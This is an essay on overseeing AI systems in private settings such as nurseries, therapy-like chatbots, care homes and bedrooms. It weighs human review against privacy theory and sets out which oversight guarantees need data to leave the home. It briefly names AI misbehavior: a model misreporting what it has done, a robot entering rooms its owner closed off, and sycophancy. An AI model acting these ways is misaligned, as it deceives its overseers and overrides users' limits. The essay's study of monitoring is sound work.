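# Overseeing AI in places where human monitoring would violate privacy

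## The private settings and how AI is normally overseen

Overseeing an AI system means finding out how it behaves once people use it and correcting it when it behaves badly. Companies that run chatbots, voice assistants and robots mostly do this by recording their interactions with users, using software to flag the worrying ones, and having people read, listen to or watch some of them. Each system is built around a model, a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusted while working through examples. Because nobody wrote that behavior line by line, engineers have to observe a chatbot to learn how it will treat a frightened teenager; they cannot tell from the code.

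In some places, human monitoring itself does harm. People undress in bedrooms, lie half-dressed in hospital beds, and tell a therapist what they have told nobody else, and children talk to their toys. A company that puts AI into these places needs to know whether the AI behaves well as much as any other company does, but it has a much weaker claim to watch. The practical problem is what could replace the human monitor, and how much the replacement could establish. Four settings illustrate the problem: a child's room, a chatbot that someone uses as a therapist, a hospital or care home, and an adult's bedroom.

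### Four private settings

Nanit sells a baby monitor that films a child sleeping and uses AI to interpret the recordings. Schneier (2026), in *Spyware for Babies*, relays a New York Times report that the company has raised $50 million to expand its use of AI, to track speech, language and motor skills, and to keep its cameras in children's bedrooms into early adolescence. According to a reader's comment on the post, Nanit says it keeps the data secure and never sells it or uses it for marketing. That assurance addresses outside buyers but leaves open which of Nanit's own employees or contractors may view the data.

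A talking toy, such as a doll or stuffed animal, picks up a child's speech through a microphone, sends it over the internet to a language model (a model that produces text), and plays the reply through a speaker. The toy's maker, the company that runs the model, and a parent with the toy's app may all have a record of the conversation, though the child chose none of this. Fraser points out in *Back to school, into a new era of children's privacy* that American children's privacy law developed around a child who uses an online service, and fits badly when a device records whoever is in the room.

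The therapy case concerns a general chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, treated it as a therapist named Harry and confided in it before she died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts how her best friend found the exchange, nearly 1,800 pages long, on her laptop months later. Her parents had not known how bad things were, and her human therapist had not known she was suicidal. ChatGPT receives only what a user chooses to type, say or upload, but Rottenberg told it more than any camera could have caught. All of it went to OpenAI's computers, where the company's staff or contractors could in principle have read it. The people who knew her could read it only if she showed them or they opened her laptop.

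Hospitals and nursing homes install cameras and microphones to detect when a patient falls. In *Audio and video monitoring of patients in the U.S., EU, and UK*, lawyers at Hogan Lovells warn that the recordings may also show patients undressed, bathing or receiving treatment. Staff may see the footage, the company that supplied the system may want it to train the models that alert staff, and a court may later call for it as evidence. In *I Don’t Want to Become a Number*, Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues (2024) tried a prototype monitoring system in an assistive technology center in Italy. Their software can show a carer the original picture, blur it, break it into coarse pixels, replace the person with an animated figure, or remove the person altogether. The camera has to capture the scene before the software can apply any of these settings.

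The adult's bedroom may contain a voice assistant such as Amazon's Echo speaker. According to Amazon, the device by default checks nearby sound for a wake word such as "Alexa" and streams audio to the company's data centers only after it finds a match. Owners can delete their recordings, set how long Amazon stores them, and choose whether people may review them. A button cuts power to the microphones, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. The speaker sometimes mistakes another sound for the wake word and starts recording. Amazon calls this a "false wake" in its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*.

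A robot can intrude further on privacy because it moves around and carries cameras. NEO, a humanoid household robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected it to be in American homes at the end of 2026, with human operators steering it at first. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it as on sale and still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners choose the hours in which an operator may take over and can close off rooms such as the bedroom and bathroom to remote control, and 1X promises to blur the face of anyone who does not want to appear. Of the 870 readers who answered a poll in TechRadar's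 *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 340 called the arrangement awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy to have the robot do its training in their homes.

Tau Robotics, like 1X, has used a remote operator. *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that a San Francisco woman hired the company's humanoid housekeeper at $30 an hour and thought it did a solid job, with a person controlling it. Operators watch through such robots because the work currently requires it, and their watching has little to do with oversight. It also supplies data that 1X hopes to use to make the operator unnecessary.

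Encryption usually does not prevent a chatbot's provider from reading conversations. In messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the company carrying the message cannot read it. But when someone writes to a chatbot, the recipient is the provider's own model, and the provider's computers usually have to unscramble the message to compute an answer. Encrypting the message on its way to the provider still keeps out eavesdroppers on the network.

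### The steps of ordinary oversight

In human review, a person who works for the provider, directly or through a contractor, reads, listens to or watches a user's exchanges with an AI system. An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that examines the system's inputs and outputs and flags or blocks some of them. Providers differ in the details, but oversight usually follows five steps.

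| Step | What happens | Must a person see the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The provider's computers store what went in and what came out | No |
| Automated flagging | A monitor scores sessions and marks some as worrying | Not to run it, but usually to build and check it |
| Human review | Reviewers open flagged sessions and a sample of the rest | Yes |
| Correction | Engineers retrain the model or change its instructions | Usually, because someone has to judge which replies were bad |
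| Appeal | A user contests a block, a refusal or a ban | Yes, if the appeal is to mean anything |

A log is the stored record of what a system took in and what it did. A chatbot's log is mostly text, but a robot's can contain much more. The service logs of Spot, a four-legged robot, contain raw sensor data and details of how the robot's software interpreted them. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* adds that the logs may include images and sound unless the customer has switched image logging off. Retention is the length of time a provider keeps a log. Longer retention gives reviewers more to examine, but it also means more data can be stolen. Storing footage without reviewing it can also create legal risk for an institution. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells note that if a hospital stores footage of a patient being abused, a court may treat the hospital as having known about the abuse even if nobody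 watched the footage.

Classifiers do the flagging. A classifier is a model that produces a label or a score instead of a conversation. The wake-word detector in an Echo is a small one, and like every classifier it makes some errors, such as false wakes. Safety classifiers make harder judgments, such as whether a message amounts to a plan to hurt someone. They run without a human reader, and ChatGPT has too many users for people to do the first pass. OpenAI says that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which NPR calculates is more than 1.35 million people if the company's count of 900 million users is right. But classifiers usually learn what counts as worrying from examples that people have labeled by hand.

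Human reviewers then read the flagged sessions to check whether each flag was justified. They also read a sample of the unflagged sessions, because otherwise the provider would have no way to find out what the classifier misses.

The best public description of how people routinely read users' conversations at a chatbot company comes from leaked documents. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. For each prompt, a contractor summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT generated. The dashboard leaves out the username but sometimes includes a summary of the user's earlier requests, which can mention where the person may live. Before contractors see the conversations,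 OpenAI runs them through a model that removes personal information, but it acknowledges that this filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references.

Project Lily exists to improve ChatGPT's answers. It is separate from the safety review that OpenAI carries out when it detects a user planning to hurt other people, although the contractors have instructions to escalate possible safety concerns. The two purposes are hard to keep apart because the contractors' ratings feed into training, and one of the faults they help train out of ChatGPT is sycophancy, its habit of telling users what they want to hear. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits say that sycophancy in an earlier model contributed to suicides. This seems about as good a case for human review as exists, because the strangers who read private conversations are helping to correct a fault that may have cost lives.

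A lot of human reading has no such defense. Two weeks later, Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, described contractors who review requests to Microsoft's Copilot, including photographs that users upload for editing, with the faces uncensored. Many of the requests are sexual, and some involve pictures of real women who may not have consented. The contractors' job is to judge which edited image looks better, not to flag abuse. A company can thus expose users' private material to human reviewers and get very little oversight from it.

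The last step is the appeal. A user can object if the provider has closed their account or if a harmless question set off an alarm. Somebody then has to open the session and compare it with the rule, because running the same classifier again would most likely repeat the mistake. Unlike in the earlier steps, the user is asking for someone to look, which matters for privacy.

### What oversight looks for

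Providers look for three different kinds of trouble, and the private settings make each of them hard to see in its own way.

One is harm that the system does to its user. Rottenberg's case shows why a user's complaint may never arrive. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to her, but it is unclear whether she called. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. If that is right, the harm built up over months of conversation, and a reviewer who read any single reply might have found it acceptable. A small child with a talking toy is in an even worse position, with little idea what the toy shouldn't say.

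A user may also plan harm with the system's help, such as violence against someone else or a sexual image of a woman who never agreed to one. The user then has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the person in danger usually doesn't know the conversation exists. A provider that monitors for this harm is treating its customers as suspects rather than protecting them, and it has to examine a great many innocent people to find the few who are planning harm.

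The last is misbehavior by the system that nobody asked for. A false wake is a mild example. More serious examples would be a robot that enters a room its owner has closed off or a model that misreports what it has done. The user may be asleep or out when it happens, and the provider did not intend it, so no one might know about it. Any evidence is in the system's log, which for a household robot may be video of someone's bedroom.

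### From voice recordings to smart glasses

In 2019 the public first learned on a large scale that people were listening to voice assistant recordings. That April, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employees listened to Alexa recordings. MacRumors (2019) advised worried owners to stop Amazon from saving their recordings, and printed Amazon's reply that an Echo stores and sends no audio unless it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. The reply did not address the complaint about who heard the audio afterwards. By August, Google and Apple had paused human review of recordings under pressure from the European Union, while Amazon, as The Verge reported, kept its program and gave users a clearer way to opt out. In September, The Verge reported that every major voice assistant provider had used contractors to listen to recordings. Apple later made opting out the default for Siri recordings.

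Seven years later, in February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which carry a camera, microphones and an AI assistant. Workers in Nairobi at Sama, an outsourcing company, were labeling video from the glasses to train Meta's models. They described seeing bathroom visits, sex and other intimate moments to the reporters Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom, whom Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data* quotes. Workers also saw bank cards and financial documents. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) retells one case in which a pair of glasses on a bedside table recorded the wearer's partner, who had never consented.

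Some of this footage probably came from accidental activation, the same problem as in 2019. According to UploadVR, an update that made the assistant easier to talk to also made the glasses far more likely to capture an image by mistake after mishearing "Hey Meta". A speaker activated by mistake records a few seconds of sound, but a pair of glasses can photograph someone undressing.

Meta responded that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, that its privacy policy discloses this, and that it filters the data first. Its terms allow "automated or manual" review. Accounts differ on how much choice the wearers had. Gioino describes people who opted into sharing data for training, whereas The Decoder reports that users cannot turn the processing off. Meta later ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, according to The Next Web's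 *Meta cancelled the contract*. Regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations.

Buyers of the glasses sued in March, alleging that Meta had sold them as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. They also allege that some workers could see identifiable faces despite the filtering. Meta disputes the claims, and no court has ruled on them. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports that on August 31 the plaintiffs widened the case to include people who never bought or wore the glasses. They argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let workers overseas inspect the recording.

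## When being observed is itself the harm

Meta sent the footage to Sama's workers in Nairobi, who labeled it, as Sama paid them to do. Nobody stole it, so if the people in the bathroom videos suffered a wrong, it was that strangers saw them.

Observation means a person watching or listening to someone, or later going through a record of what they did. It is itself a harm when the person observed is worse off, or wronged, simply because they were observed. This differs from a data breach, in which an outsider gets data that its keeper meant to protect, and from misuse, in which someone who holds the data legitimately uses it for something the person never agreed to, such as advertising or blackmail. Encryption and passwords help prevent breaches, and rules about how data may be used help prevent misuse, but neither addresses any harm done when an authorized reviewer opens a conversation for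 exactly the purpose the company announced.

Writers on privacy give three reasons why observation is bad. Observing a person may wrong them even if nothing comes of it. It may also destroy something that depends on privacy, such as a patient's frankness. And a recording may leave the person open to later exposure, even if nobody has looked at it yet.

### What the theories of privacy say about looking

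In American law, the idea that exposure can wrong someone even if it does him no other harm goes back to *The Right to Privacy*, an 1890 paper by the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. Newspapers had begun to print gossip and snapshots of private people. Libel law didn't help, because it dealt with damage to a person's reputation and ignored his feelings. Property law fitted badly too. Suppose a man writes in his diary that he and his wife ate dinner apart. The note has no literary merit and no market price, yet nobody who comes across the diary may publish the fact. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts were really protecting "an inviolate personality", as part of a general right to be let alone. They thought this right should cover conversation, conduct and even facial expressions as well as writing.

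Warren and Brandeis were arguing against publication, though. They cited with approval a judge's remark that a court would have stopped one of George III's doctors from printing a diary of what he saw and heard at the king's bedside. Nobody had objected to the doctor being there. A contractor who rates a chat and closes it publishes nothing, so their 1890 argument needs another step to cover him. They come close to supplying it when they write that each person may ordinarily decide how far his thoughts and emotions are shared with others, since even a single reviewer is another person.

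Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what someone loses in such cases. On the control account, you lose privacy when you lose control over your information. On the access account, you lose it only when somebody actually accesses the information. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account with a story in which he leaves his diary in a coffee shop and returns half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells him truthfully that she kept it shut so that nobody would read it. He had lost control over the diary, but his secrets are still secret, and he feels relieved rather than injured.

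Julie Inness, the control account's most thorough defender, offers a counterexample to the access account. A woman sees a peeping Tom coming to her bedroom window and hides under the bed. On the access account, he has only threatened her privacy, because he has not seen her. Inness thinks that having to hide in one's own bedroom is the core of the violation. Macnish answers that the man violated a private space by looking into the room, and that forcing her to hide is a further wrong of a different kind. This answer seems fair, but it implies that a remote operator who sees an unmade bed through the cameras of a household robot such as NEO has already intruded, even if nobody is in the room.

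The dispute matters for AI oversight because it affects how we judge stored logs that nobody reads. If a provider stores a million bedroom recordings and opens none, nobody has lost privacy under the access account, but everyone recorded has under the control account. Still, Macnish does not conclude that unread records are harmless. In another version of his story, the stranger has not read the diary but pretends she has and demands £100,000 to keep quiet, which leaves her victim worse off than if she had read every page and said nothing.

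He also borrows the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's way of sorting risky decisions by who decides, who gains and who bears the harm. While the diary is in my pocket, I do all three. Once someone else has it, that person decides whether to open it and may gain from doing so, while any harm falls on me. An AI company that stores private recordings is in the same position, since it can gain training data by opening them while its users bear the exposure. People who cannot find out whether a record has been read will sensibly behave as if it has. Jeremy Bentham designed his panopticon around this effect, as a prison whose inmates could never tell whether the warder in the central tower was watching them.

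Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why a nurse may see what a technician should not, which neither earlier account does. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that people should gather and share information according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient tells a doctor about his body but not his salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). A later statement of the theory, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), describes every flow of information by five things: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it passes. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle, and examples include "with consent", "in confidence" and "because the law requires it".

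A change in any of the five parameters can turn an acceptable flow of information into a violation. People on a street can all see one another, but a camera removes this reciprocity because the person being filmed cannot see who is watching. The same is true in a home, where the owner can see and talk to a cleaner in the bedroom but cannot see an operator watching through a robot's cameras.

An obvious weakness of the theory is that it starts by presuming in favor of existing norms. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may call this naive, since norms often survive because they suit the powerful. She therefore judges new practices by the interests of those affected, by ethical and political values and, most distinctively, by the purposes of the setting itself. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, keep changing doctors or stay away, and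 medicine then fails at its purpose. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, mentions a survey of scientists' writing about the theory that found varying levels of comprehension "but no dissenters".

### The argument against human monitoring

From these ideas one can build an argument about all four private settings, with five premises:

1. Each setting has norms about who may look and listen, and a provider's reviewers are not among those people.
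2. Someone who looks in breach of such norms wrongs the person, even if nothing follows.
3. Routine looking also damages what the setting is for.
4. Users do not repair this by accepting the provider's terms.
5. What reviewers would catch does not justify watching everybody.

If all five are true, routine human monitoring in these settings is unacceptable. None of them is beyond dispute.

Parents do nothing wrong by watching infants, who would be in danger if nobody did, and neither do nurses who look in on sleeping patients. A nurse may see a patient half-dressed because she is there to care for that patient, who can see her and ask her to leave. An engineer at the company whose camera alerts the nurse is a new recipient with a different job. Medical norms cover more than records, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Medicine* includes bodily modesty and intimacy among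 the expectations they protect. Likewise, buying a baby monitor does not by itself give the company's staff the parents' place in the nursery. The norms for watching a child also change as the child grows, even if the camera stays in place.

A better objection is that people's expectations are changing, and many people accept cameras. Mujirishvili and colleagues review research in which older adults thought it was worth losing some privacy to stay in their own homes, and worried less about privacy when the technology could save their lives. The evidence is thin. A review of video-based systems found only 22 empirical studies, and participants in nine of them had no direct contact with the technology they were judging. Acceptance also seems to depend on details such as how badly the person needs help. Accepting a camera that calls a carer after a fall doesn't mean accepting reviewers who watch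 a sample of one's ordinary evenings. Still, the first premise is weaker for a care home than for a bedroom, and it could weaken further.

A reviewer can wrong a user by looking at them, even if the reviewer sees thousands of strangers, is probably bored by most of what they see, and usually doesn't know anyone's name. Anonymity mainly protects reputation, and Warren and Brandeis separated injury to reputation from injury to the person. Few people would undress in front of a stranger just because he didn't know their name. Anonymity is also hard to achieve when the record is a face, or a conversation that mentions where the user lives. Removing names still makes the wrong smaller, and a provider that must use reviewers should certainly do it.

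The fullest defense of this premise comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). In 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen, and afterwards had about 50 counseling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. The administrator of Allen's estate sued and asked for Beyer's notes. Redmond and Beyer refused to hand them over, so the judge told the jury it could presume the notes were unfavorable, and the jury awarded $545,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two. It recognized a privilege in federal courts that prevents judges from forcing a licensed therapist to disclose what a patient said in confidence during treatment.

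Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that a doctor can often treat a physical illness based on an examination and tests, whereas psychotherapy works only if the patient talks frankly about "facts, emotions, memories, and fears". The mere possibility of disclosure may therefore undermine the treatment. He added that the courts would gain little by refusing the privilege, because patients who expected a judge to read the notes would not make the damaging admissions that could serve as evidence.

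The appeals court had wanted judges to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. The Supreme Court rejected that too, because patients could not know in advance how a judge would decide. It said that such an uncertain privilege was "little better than no privilege at all".

The ruling covers only what courts can make licensed professionals disclose, so it does not stop OpenAI's staff from reading conversations, but its reasoning still applies. A provider that tells users its staff may read some conversations is making the kind of uncertain promise that Stevens thought nearly worthless. And if he was right that people who fear disclosure don't make the statements in the first place, human monitoring of therapy-like chats would partly defeat its own purpose, because the users in most danger would stop writing the messages that reviewers were looking for.

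Justice Scalia, dissenting, asked how psychotherapy had become a thriving practice before any such privilege existed. "Were the patients paying money to lie to their analysts all those years?" He doubted that many patients had lawsuits on their minds, and pointed out that the majority offered no evidence that they did. People also confide in their mothers, he wrote, and there is no mother-child privilege. Sophie Rottenberg's nearly 1,800 pages, written to a company that could have read them, seem to support him, but the possibility of being read only inhibits people who think about it. Some of the users whose prompts OpenAI's contractors read had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote, which suggests that they did not expect an audience and would have minded one. On this evidence, people can be frank under monitoring they don't know about, but a provider could hardly defend its monitoring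 on that basis.

Trainee therapists provide another counterexample to the idea that any observer ruins treatment. They commonly record sessions for a supervisor to review, and their clients still get useful therapy. But the client knows who will watch and why, and the supervisor is a clinician with the same duty of confidence as the trainee. In Nissenbaum's terms, the information has gone to one more recipient of the same kind under the same principle. A chatbot company could imitate this by asking a few users to let named clinicians read their sessions. The users who agreed might differ a good deal from those who refused, so the company would learn less about those who refused.

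The premise holds better in some of the other settings than in others. Stevens's contrast between talking and physical examination makes it weaker for a hospital ward. In a bedroom, observation damages intimacy. Macnish takes up James Rachels's idea that people define their relationships partly by how much privacy they give up to each other, and a reviewer who sees what a lover sees gets the same access without any relationship. A small child talking to a toy doesn't know that anyone might be listening, so she won't hold back. The case against listening to her has to rest on the wrong of listening itself and on what may happen to the recording later.

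**Does consent remove the harm?** Adults may choose to be watched, and users of these products did accept the terms. But Nissenbaum objects to treating notice and consent as enough regardless of the practice, because consent is only one transmission principle among many. The comparison with the trainee's client is probably more persuasive. That client knows who the observer will be, and can refuse the recording and look for help elsewhere. Someone who taps "agree" to use a chatbot usually doesn't know whether there are reviewers, let alone who they are. Some users do give real consent, though. If a man who lives alone schedules an hour for a human operator to steer his robot around the kitchen, he knows what he is allowing, and the argument gives no reason to stop him.

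Human reviewers might have noticed what was happening to Rottenberg. Scalia complained that the majority in *Jaffee* praised the benefits of confidentiality and left out the harm, which he called "occasional injustice". With AI systems, the harm could be a death. But by OpenAI's own figure, only 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning, so reviewers who sampled conversations at random would expose a great many people for each one in danger. The argument against monitoring also applies only to routine monitoring. It leaves open whether a person should step in when there are strong signs of danger, as some therapists must when a patient threatens someone.

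Even so, this is the premise most likely to fail. Nissenbaum herself accepts that doctors may sometimes pass patients' information to public health officials against the patients' wishes, to contain a disease. If only human monitoring could detect a serious and common harm from a talking toy, parents would have to choose between accepting the reviewers and taking the toy away. The quality of the substitutes therefore affects both whether companies need human monitoring and whether it is wrong.

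### Hard cases

Suppose a man watches his neighbor through her bedroom window every night for a year. He takes no pictures and tells nobody, and she never finds out. The watching doesn't change her behavior, and his death ends any risk of exposure. If he wronged her, he did so just by looking. Under the control account, the access account and contextual integrity, this is a violation. Someone who thinks that only effects matter could reply that we condemn the man because watchers like him usually do cause trouble. That position is hard to disprove, but it also implies that a company may watch its customers in bed if it hides the practice well enough and never acts on what it sees. Better concealment would then make the watching more acceptable, which seems backwards.

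The theories disagree about a recording that nobody plays. Suppose an Echo mistakes a word for "Alexa" at night and sends a few seconds of a couple's conversation to Amazon, which deletes the sound unheard. On the control account, the couple lost some privacy when the sound left the room. On the access account, they risked losing privacy but did not lose any. Nissenbaum does not treat every act of collection as a violation, so she would ask where the sound went and on what terms. The disagreement is smaller in practice, because on any of these views the couple's risk depends on how long Amazon keeps the recording and how many people could play it. Macnish would add that if the couple know about the recording and cannot tell whether anyone has heard it, they may start talking differently in their bedroom.

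Suppose a friend stays the night with someone who owns a household robot. The owner has agreed to remote operation, but the friend has not. The owner can decide who comes into the house, but he cannot waive his friend's privacy for her. A sign in the hall would tell her about the robot, but reading it would not mean she had agreed to be watched. The plaintiffs suing Meta similarly say that noticing a pair of smart glasses is not the same as agreeing to have the footage reviewed overseas. Blurring the friend's face would hide her identity, but a remote operator could still see what she was doing.

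The company cannot ask a guest for permission if it does not know she is there. Mujirishvili and colleagues describe cameras that stop recording when someone wears a certain token or makes a certain gesture, but the guest would have to learn the signal. It would be fairer to make the owner's consent lapse whenever a second person enters the room. The robot would then need a way to detect the guest without showing her to the operator.

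The hardest case may be the teenager whose parent consents for her. A fifteen-year-old girl talks to a chatbot about her father, who has ticked the box that lets the company review her conversations. Nissenbaum observes that a norm can make a parent's consent necessary, sufficient or both. For a fifteen-year-old, it is reasonable to call it necessary but not sufficient. Her father can decide whether she uses the product, but his permission should not let the company's staff, or him, read what she confides. She understands what it means for someone to read her conversations, and she would probably stop writing if she knew someone did. Parents will object that teenagers are the users who most need protecting, which is a good reason to want an alert when she is in danger but a much weaker reason to have somebody read her ordinary complaints about her family.

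A parent's consent has to be enough for an infant, because nobody else can give it. But a woman of twenty may find that a company still holds years of video of her in her crib, which she never agreed to and her parents had long forgotten. Parents can reasonably consent to watching their baby tonight, but their authority to consent to decades of storage is much more doubtful. A company could avoid the question by deleting the video early.

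### Whether a machine can observe

The wrong described so far involves human observers. If software that reads a conversation does not observe anyone, a provider could use it to monitor every session in every bedroom without committing that wrong.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made the best-known argument for that view while defending the National Security Agency's surveillance of Americans. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005) wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He argued that a computer is not a sentient being, and that it keeps most private data away from human readers by searching a huge volume of messages for names, addresses and phone numbers that might matter. The argument makes one claim about what privacy is and another about what happens in practice, and the practical claim is much easier to accept.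 If people would otherwise read everything, a monitor that clears 999 of every 1,000 conversations keeps human reviewers from reading those 999.

Posner held that fear of blackmail or political intimidation was the only valid reason to forbid officials to inspect the messages the computer had picked out. He saw no harm in the looking itself, even by a person. Someone who thinks the man at the window wronged his neighbor therefore cannot accept Posner's whole view of surveillance, though she can still accept his view of machines on the ground that being looked at requires someone to look.

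Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, tried to show that using a machine to analyze personal data does not prevent a breach of privacy. If the machine understands what it reads, it breaches the person's privacy just as a human reader would. If it does not, a human has to finish the analysis, and that human breaches the person's privacy. Müller thought computers of the time did not understand anything, so his argument depended mainly on the second case. His evidence was that automated searches for rare and dangerous people produce mostly false positives. One American terrorism database held 325,000 names, which officials said represented more than 200,000 people. Nearly all of these people must have been innocent, but somebody had to look at the data to tell who was innocent.

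The argument works for people whom the machine flags, but not obviously for the rest, whose messages no human opens. A human also no longer always has to step in, since a monitor attached to a chatbot can block a reply or display a crisis line by itself. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a monitor understands the conversation, and a company cannot wait for them to settle the question. It can, however, decide whether any person will be able to open what the monitor has read. If a person can, the recording is like the diary on the stranger's table, and users run the risk that Macnish describes.

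Other critics think the focus on human readers is mistaken. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, Schneier discusses the British spy agency GCHQ, which collected millions of webcam images from innocent Yahoo users, and rejects the idea that such collection invades privacy only once a person sees the images. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, likewise says that whether a computer or a human does the scrutinizing is not the most important issue. In another essay, it argues that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because it determines how much information the eavesdropper flags or keeps, and how subtle that information is. A model that can summarize a year of conversations is a far more capable eavesdropper than the keyword searches Posner had in mind.

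Such a machine can also infer things that nobody said. Nissenbaum retells a story of Ruth Gavison's in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him was a murderer. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. Only the two remarks together reveal that the guest is a murderer. A monitor that listened to a bedroom for a month could combine many such remarks, and a company might then close an account or call the police based on the result.

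These dangers are serious, but they come from inference and power. A machine can hurt people in these ways, but it remains uncertain whether it does to them what the man at the window did. The distinction matters in practice because a company can limit what a monitor is able to conclude, keep or do, but not what a human reviewer has already seen.

An experiment in *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) bears on the claim that people censor themselves even in front of machines. In it, 239 people talked to a virtual interviewer, an animated figure on a screen that asked the kind of questions used to screen for health problems. Some participants believed that software controlled the figure, and others believed that a person did. The first group reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves than the second and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also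 showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them more willing to disclose.

This favors Posner's intuition, at least as a description of how people feel, because the thought of a human operator made them guarded. A later experiment on a different question also favors it. *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (Ho, Hancock and Miner, 2018) found that people benefited as much from sharing their feelings with a partner they believed was a chatbot as with one they believed was a person.

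Neither experiment tested a machine that reports to a person. A closer test would tell all participants that software was conducting the interview, and tell half of them that staff might read any answer the software flagged as worrying. If that half became as guarded as the people who believed a human was operating the system, automated monitoring with human follow-up would reduce frankness about as much as human monitoring does. Until someone runs that test, the findings of Lucas and colleagues apply most directly to a monitor that never hands a session to a person.

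## What oversight can guarantee, and what each guarantee requires someone to see

A provider that gives up human review may still achieve most of what it wanted the review to do, depending on what that was. A parent wants a toy never to frighten her child. A regulator wants to know how often toys of that kind frighten children, and a family whose child came to harm wants somebody to find out what happened. All three want oversight, but they need very different information from the child's room.

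*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and based on three workshops and 87 papers, sorts monitoring into six categories by subject, such as whether a system still works as intended and whether it is secure against attack. It lists the risk of infringing privacy as an obstacle to all six. For private settings, it is more useful to sort oversight by what someone learns from it, because that determines what information has to leave the setting.

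### Five guarantees

"Guarantee" is a generous word here, since each of these comes with a margin of error.

| Guarantee | What it would establish | Least that must leave the private space | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The harmful reply or action never happens | Nothing, if the monitor runs on the device | Nobody |
| Case detection | This particular session went wrong | An alert that identifies the session or the person | Someone who can step in, such as a parent or clinician |
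| Rate estimate | How often sessions go wrong | The number of sessions checked and the number that failed | The provider, a regulator or the public |
| Software verification | Which model, monitor and settings are running | A fingerprint of the software, with nothing about the user | Whoever is checking the provider's claims |
| Redress | What happened to one person, and what would put it right | The part of the record that shows the harm | A provider, regulator or court with the power to act |

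A monitor inside a toy can prevent harm by blocking a bad reply before the speaker plays it, without anyone outside the room knowing. But the company learns nothing from this about the bad replies the monitor let through, so it needs one of the other guarantees to find out whether its prevention works.

Case detection needs very little data, but even that can reveal a lot. If a chatbot warns a father that his fifteen-year-old daughter may be suicidal, he learns what she most wanted to keep from him, even though none of her conversation has left her phone. An alert that appears only on the user's own screen avoids this and might help an adult, but it is useless to a four-year-old.

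A rate estimate shows how often things go wrong but not in which conversations, and a provider can produce one without anyone reading them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran automated classifiers over all the conversations of a group of heavy voice users and a random sample of conversations from other users, with no human review. A similar count of a toy's dangerous replies would help a regulator decide whether the toy should be on sale, but it would not help a child who had heard one.

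Software verification reveals the least about users and the least about harm. It matters because it shows whether the product in the nursery runs the software that was tested. If a laboratory tested version 4 of a toy and the child's toy runs version 5, the test results describe a different product.

Redress is the one guarantee that nearly always requires a person to read or hear what happened, though the user can choose that person and decide how much to show them. Someone first has to notice the harm, which can be difficult even for adults. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on people's own devices and found that its confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers, so users had no cue that anything was wrong. A record also has to survive. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?"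 There may not be if the provider has deleted every conversation to protect its users. For adults, keeping the record on the user's device, locked so that only the user can release it, solves much of this problem.

### What a clean sample shows

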